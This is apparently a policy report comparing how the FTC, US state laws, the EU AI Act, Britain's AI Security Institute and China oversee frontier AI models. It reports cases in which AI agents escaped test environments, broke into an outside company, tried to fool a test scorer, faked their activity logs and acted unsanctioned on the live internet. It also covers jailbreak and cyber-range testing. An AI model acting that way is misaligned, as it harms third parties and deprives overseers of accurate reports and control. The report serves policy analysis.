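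The FTC is using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

These tests suit some AI incidents better than others. A company that advertised safeguards it did not have could face a deception case. The Hugging Face attack fits them less well, because the main victim was another business and the agents were not yet for sale. The accord might make deception cases easier to bring, since a company that publicly claimed to follow it but never hired an auditor would have made a false statement about its safety.

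Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so the FTC has some influence even before it brings a case. The agency can also subpoena internal records that the accord does not require companies to disclose. But the FTC is investigating past conduct, and its demands do not require companies to report future incidents.

### Self-policing and outside checks

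Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and argues that the United States must keep its lead over China. Clayton wants candid talks that keep the government informed without holding developers back. The Medicare case offers some support for this approach. Australian officials missed the breach for almost three months and learned of it because OpenAI searched its own records and told them. A government that punished every admission harshly would give companies a reason to stop looking. To avoid this, Australia plans to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties.

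The main objection is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company's controls work. OpenAI had monitoring tools and on-call staff in June, but they did not stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. According to Basu, the New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Officials relying on the company's assurances that spring could not have discovered this.

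Outside reviewers can help, but the company may decide what they examine. OpenAI commissioned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. Their 91-page analysis corrected part of the public account by finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than looking for answers. METR called the access an excellent precedent. But OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the June alert and the week OpenAI took to realise that its agents were responsible.

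Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, doubts that companies racing one another will invest enough in burdensome security without government oversight. Despite the competition, OpenAI paused some model work and delayed the release of Astra after the attack, but only once a victim had made the problem public.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. A US law requiring developers to notify victims and the government within 72 hours of discovering an incident would have changed little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public the day after it found the evidence. In Australia, the same rule would have brought notice of the Medicare breach by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it came but still eight weeks after the breach. The rest of the delay came from OpenAI's failure to notice what its agent had done. Shortening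 that delay would take better monitoring and someone outside the company with the authority to check it.

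## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring some of the disclosures that the US federal government leaves to companies' discretion. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

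Under all three laws, the developer tests its own AI model, writes down its methods and results, and publishes them or sends them to an authority. The authority reads the documents and can seek a penalty if they are missing or false. No official has to approve a release. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards, because they hold much of the expertise, while government bodies verify their claims. The EU law gives officials a right to examine a model, but neither state law does, so the state laws rely more on trust than on verification.

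### What the two states require

Both state laws cover foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's repealed order. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other major modifications in that count. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer", and has many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

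A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

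The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. Both states make it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework.

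The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. All this can go in the system card, the technical document companies tend to publish with a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why. Since the report can come out on release day, outsiders may get no time to react before customers start using the model.

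A developer needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Large developers must instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator to agree to one. Because the summary covers only assessments the company has made, a company that assesses less has less to report. Arnold and Llerena warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that such rules reward companies for skipping assessments unless the law sets minimum requirements. The framework duty limits this somewhat, since the company must say how it assesses risk from internal use and then do so.

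California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

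California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but neither law's main penalty clause covers their failure to do so.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and charges large developers for the office's running costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that identifies its owners and contacts. The office does not judge the model, so this is registration rather than preclearance. But the office can write rules and add reporting requirements, so it could fix some of the law's gaps without new legislation.

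### Changes to state law in 2026

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment aligned most of the act's definitions with those in California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final law sets lower fines than its sponsors first proposed and omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

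Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It uses the same template and adds the country's first requirement for annual independent audits of large developers, according to Dougherty (2026). Latham & Watkins reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, that the audits start a year later, and that the penalties match New York's.

California prepared for audits without yet requiring them. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of auditors and standards for their independence (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Two months later an expert panel appointed by Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout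 training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Under the panel's proposals, the state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Two of the panel's smaller proposals address problems that had already appeared. One would cut the 15-day reporting period to 48 hours, and the other would have officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting each company hire its own. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office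 in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Using the estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it would need about

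6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is over the European line and well under California's. The EU applies no revenue test. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so officials may hear of a model before its release. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it should not count.

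Developers of these models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The most important risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

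The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and those that do not sign it must do so another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

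Under that chapter, a developer first writes a framework with its own risk tiers and criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. For each model, it then prepares a Safety and Security Model Report covering the evaluations, the safeguards, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers are generally expected to involve independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

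The model report is due at the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. As in California, the authority may therefore receive the results on the day of release, but it gets the full report rather than a summary. The public may see only a condensed version or nothing.

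The AI Office's powers go well beyond those of the states. Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the interface that other programs use to query it, or access to the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

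Even so, this testing power mostly covers models already on sale. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and it sets no waiting period in which officials could test the model.

The AI Office could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted shortly before that date, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

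The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". This was the first public mention of recall in connection with particular incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

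### One incident under three laws

Suppose something like the Hugging Face attack happens in 2027, when all three laws will be in force. During an internal hacking test, a company's agents escape their test environment, break into another firm's servers and copy private files. Nobody is hurt. At noon on 1 February, the company's staff find proof that its models were responsible.

| Law | Deadline if the incident is reportable | Recipient | Is it reportable? |
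|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 16 February | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | Noon on 4 February | New York's Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
| AI Act, for a company that signed the Code | 6 February | EU AI Office | Arguably |

The answers under the American laws depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois use the same one. Three of its four categories require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The hypothetical attack involves none of these three.

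The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to provoke it, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the first two conditions were arguably met. The test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, though it was not yet clear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena considered the catastrophic risk condition the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and fell far short of killing 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

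California officials agreed that the attack was not reportable. On 10 August Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding makes the case for deception much stronger than it was at the hearing, but it does not establish whether catastrophic risk had increased. A state official could reasonably treat an autonomous attack on a real company as evidence of increased risk, since the statute lists unsupervised cyber attacks among the ways a catastrophe could happen.

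In Europe, the Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day limit would fit this attack. But the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and a company could argue that the exemption for research and testing covers a model it has never sold.

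OpenAI filed a report with the Commission anyway after another incident. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and some of the agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving the report but would not say when. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act required one. The filing therefore shows that OpenAI wanted to keep the regulator informed, but it isn't evidence that the reporting duty works.

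A report that met every deadline might still contain little detail. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use. Officials would not necessarily learn how hard the test environment was to escape or how long the company took to notice. Neither state's law requires the developer to tell the firm its agents broke into, even though that firm has the most urgent need to know.

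Arnold and Llerena would widen the duty to include unexpected dangerous capabilities and security failures, even when they cause no harm, and let officials demand details afterwards. They also think many incidents could be reported later than current deadlines allow, so that staff can deal with the problem first. Newsom's panel instead wants rapid reporting, with a 48-hour limit. A short notice within two days and a full report some weeks later would largely satisfy both, and Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where rapid reporting would hinder repairs.

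### Standards that companies write for themselves

A California State Assembly committee analysis observed that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. Companies only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A vague framework is therefore legally safer for a company than an ambitious one, because it is harder to violate. The EU's Code specifies in more detail what a framework must contain, but it also lets developers choose which risks are acceptable.

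Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as a way to gather evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. They argue that AI changes so quickly that fixed rules could lock in the wrong precautions, while waiting for certainty could leave people unprotected. They also say that California needs to go beyond SB 53, with better means of evaluating models and fuller information on serious incidents.

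The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, has warned that many are quietly weakening their safety commitments, KQED reported. SB 53 makes such changes public by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer can still lower its standards, and can do so before publishing its reasons. A misleading statement about its compliance is a separate violation unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

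### Enforcement

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's first year has largely supported this objection. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in November over cyber attacks by its agents. However, the state learned of the Hugging Face attack from the companies' public statements rather than from an SB 53 report.

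The penalties are also small relative to revenue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading laboratories. Damage to a company's reputation could matter more, and penalties for repeated violations could add up, but both depend on officials being able to detect violations. Illinois's audits address this most directly, though they do not begin until 2028.

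Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI attack because it required annual outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Wiener has an obvious interest in this view, and nobody can test it now. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after opposition from OpenAI and eight members of Congress, who called its concerns hypothetical. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

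European officials can impose larger fines, but Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than big fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers at developers of general-purpose models. Their information may be especially useful for checking a model report, since the company chose the tests and wrote up the results.

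### Duplicated paperwork

From January 2027 a large developer will have to comply with the laws of three states and the EU, each with its own forms, contacts and deadlines. Industry usually complains that these differing requirements waste staff time, and this is one of the main arguments for a federal law that displaces state ones.

The burden of complying with several state laws looks smaller when the laws are compared in detail. Illinois closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework. A company can meet both California's and New York's publication rules with one system card, and it can meet the different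 incident deadlines by working to the shortest.

Both states also let their agencies designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as their own. A developer that complies with the designated standard then satisfies the state's reporting duty, though New York would still require a copy of each report. No general federal rule exists to designate, so for now developers must follow each state's own reporting rules.

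Because three states adopted the same definition of an incident, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside all three laws. New York can add reporting requirements by regulation, but California would need a new law to change the definition.

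## The UK AI Security Institute, which tests without legal power

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many frontier models before their release, although no British law requires companies to provide access. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model but mostly has to wait until the model is on sale. AISI can test earlier because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers give it access voluntarily, but in September 2026 it lacked access to at least one important model.

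### Origins and resources

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers.

In September 2024, when ministers were planning an AI bill, a report from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, advised them to make AISI an independent body devoted to science and to resist calls to turn it into a regulator. Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* lists people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which had an interest in what the report recommended, among those who helped develop it. The government followed half of the advice, as AISI has no regulatory powers but is still part of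 the department.

Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the best-funded government AI body in the world. Published comparisons with CAISI imply that AISI spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year and has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. AISI's staff include AI researchers, engineers and red-teamers. For cyber work, it also draws on private firms and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security.

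### Access by agreement

Under voluntary agreements, developers give AISI a model before deployment, sometimes in a configuration that customers cannot buy. AISI reports what it finds, but developers do not need its approval to release the model. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in August that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

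In return, the developers get skilled testing from AISI, which has measured models' hacking ability since 2023 and can compare a new model with its predecessors. AISI's lack of legal power may also help, because a company has less to fear from showing an unfinished model to scientists who cannot fine it.

### The promised legislation

Keir Starmer's government promised a comprehensive AI bill, but it never appeared. There was still no movement under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reviewed the position in the autumn of 2026. Existing regulators for data protection, competition and communications deal with AI within their own fields.

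Ministers have repeatedly said they might legislate. In August Narayan told Reuters the government would consider a law forcing companies to test before deployment if that became the right tool, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. On 12 October, after the Medicare breach in Australia, Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords. The changes would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

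Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Polo added that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident. A hospital would then have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the agent's developer would not.

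Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed stricter rules in a private member's bill introduced in September and drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also let the government monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such systems. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law and Sobel's lacked government support.

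Prime Minister Burnham has put more effort into an international agreement. On 30 November he proposed four guardrails, one of which would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to raise the matter there. Trump had already dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

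### How AISI tests a model

In its simplest tests, AISI asks a model scientific questions and compares its score with that of human experts. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge. A model that answers questions well may not be useful in practical work, so AISI also looks at whether models help people in a laboratory. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says they were helping non-experts succeed at tasks that would previously have been beyond them.

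To test safeguards, red-teamers measure how long it takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The time rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. That is a real obstacle to a casual user but only a small one to a determined group. AISI found some way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

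To test hacking ability, AISI uses "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The challenges have four levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks for technically minded non-experts to those for experts. The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert-level task until 2025, but by April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was succeeding at 73% of them.

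AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves, measured by the time a person would need. In the December 2025 report, this length was doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to under five months, or more than fivefold growth a year.

Capture-the-flag challenges test skills one at a time, but a real intruder has to get through many steps in a row. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. Ranges are much harder because a model can fail at any step. If an attack has 32 steps and a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each, it will finish the attack only about 3% of the time (0.9^32 ≈ 0.034). The odds are better in real attempts, because a model can go back and try another way.

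### Mythos Preview on the first ranges

AISI had early access to Mythos Preview and tested it on "The Last Ones", the 32-step range it later used for Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

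Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good models could differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The first success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model. This is a problem for any system that tests a model only once, before release.

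| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version, May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

### Zero Energy

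AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems are separate, each with its own accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and security software runs on the machines. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal, and the NCSC found no complete route when it reviewed the design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

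The model starts on a computer attached to the network, without any login details, and must recover the password hash of the research system's main administrator account. A hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and attackers can often use it to log in without knowing the password.

AISI expected that no public model would solve the range in 2026. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one GPT-6 Astra run. Twelve successes in twelve completed runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and this estimate applies only to this network.

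Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

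Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off.
- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects stored login details was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the setup of a router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.

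The router mistake matters most for interpreting the result because it started the models partly inside the network. The test therefore shows little about whether they could have got in from the internet. They still had no passwords, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, presumably on the same faulty network. AISI will correct the error in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network.

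AISI nevertheless describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better supporting software, more computing time or a human guide could make the models more effective. The description is fair as a statement about ability, but it doesn't settle how well the models would perform against an alert security team. The network was also small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment found in real companies. Old equipment would usually help an attacker, while cloud services might help or hinder.

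Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies unaided. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to patch exposed systems within hours.

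The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail the frontier by four to six months. Since GPT-6.2 Astra launched in mid-November, that would be between March and May. The forecast is uncertain because, when AISI measured the gap earlier in 2026, it cautioned that the figure did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

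### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its own safety rules. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

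AISI said its results supported the rating, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*. The results bear mainly on the second route, because the models received only an objective, the target was hardened, and the techniques were new. The match is imperfect because the target was a simulation and the router mistake removed part of the start of the attack. OpenAI set the threshold, ran the first tests and decided the rating, so outside evidence that supports the rating is useful. It would have been more useful if AISI had found a "Critical" model that its developer had rated lower.

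### Effects on safeguards and releases

The public evidence that AISI changes what companies do is about safeguards. It includes vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding when they released models. The British government says AISI works with developers to fix weaknesses before models are widely used. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes repeated rounds of internal and external jailbreak testing and repair, in which it retests the model for jailbreaks found earlier. AISI tested Astra before its release, but OpenAI's description does not link specific repairs to specific outside testers.

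No AISI finding is known to have stopped or postponed a release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, just before its launch, and the Zero Energy results came out about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI could have known the findings before customers got the model, if AISI shared them immediately, but most defenders had to wait until publication. Publication allowed the NCSC to issue its advice to every British organisation with the evidence attached, which it could not have done if the test had stayed confidential.

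### An incident in AISI's own tests

On 28 July AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in ten runs an agent left its task and took "autonomous, unsanctioned action on the live internet", aimed at real people and organisations. Most of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

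AISI disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It then tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). All the Zero Energy runs took place with the internet off. This protected outsiders, but it made Zero Energy harder than a real attack in one respect, because a real attacker would have internet access.

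The episode weakens the assumption that a government laboratory is automatically a safe place to test a dangerous model, and it gives developers a legitimate reason to ask about AISI's security before sharing one.

### Models that AISI did not receive

Anthropic did not give AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, acknowledged this in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, and wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as part of a pattern, with Anthropic twice declining to submit a model within a month.

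The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI, Mint reported. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The companies received a request, not an order, and AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so some later accounts go too far in saying that the administration blocked access.

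On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not name the others, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Narayan was confident that access would continue but warned that a country relying on foreign technology cannot assume any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI still had access to at least OpenAI's models in November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

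AISI's record shows that a government needs no statute to recruit capable people, examine models before release and publish results without driving developers to withdraw. Good relations and useful work seem to have been enough for most models, but they were not enough for Mythos 5.1. In that case, AISI had no official to appeal to and no deadline to invoke.

Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, thinks Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Such a rule would give AISI a stronger claim to access models that companies want to sell to British customers. It would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. A company could also still face conflicting instructions from the British and American governments.

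## Chinese filing and testing before public release

In China, a company generally must assess the safety of a generative AI service and file the service with the state before offering it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can keep a service off the market until it is satisfied, whereas Britain's AISI depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The assessment mostly covers political and unlawful content, and hardly covers the dangers that AISI and CAISI test for.

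### Who has to file

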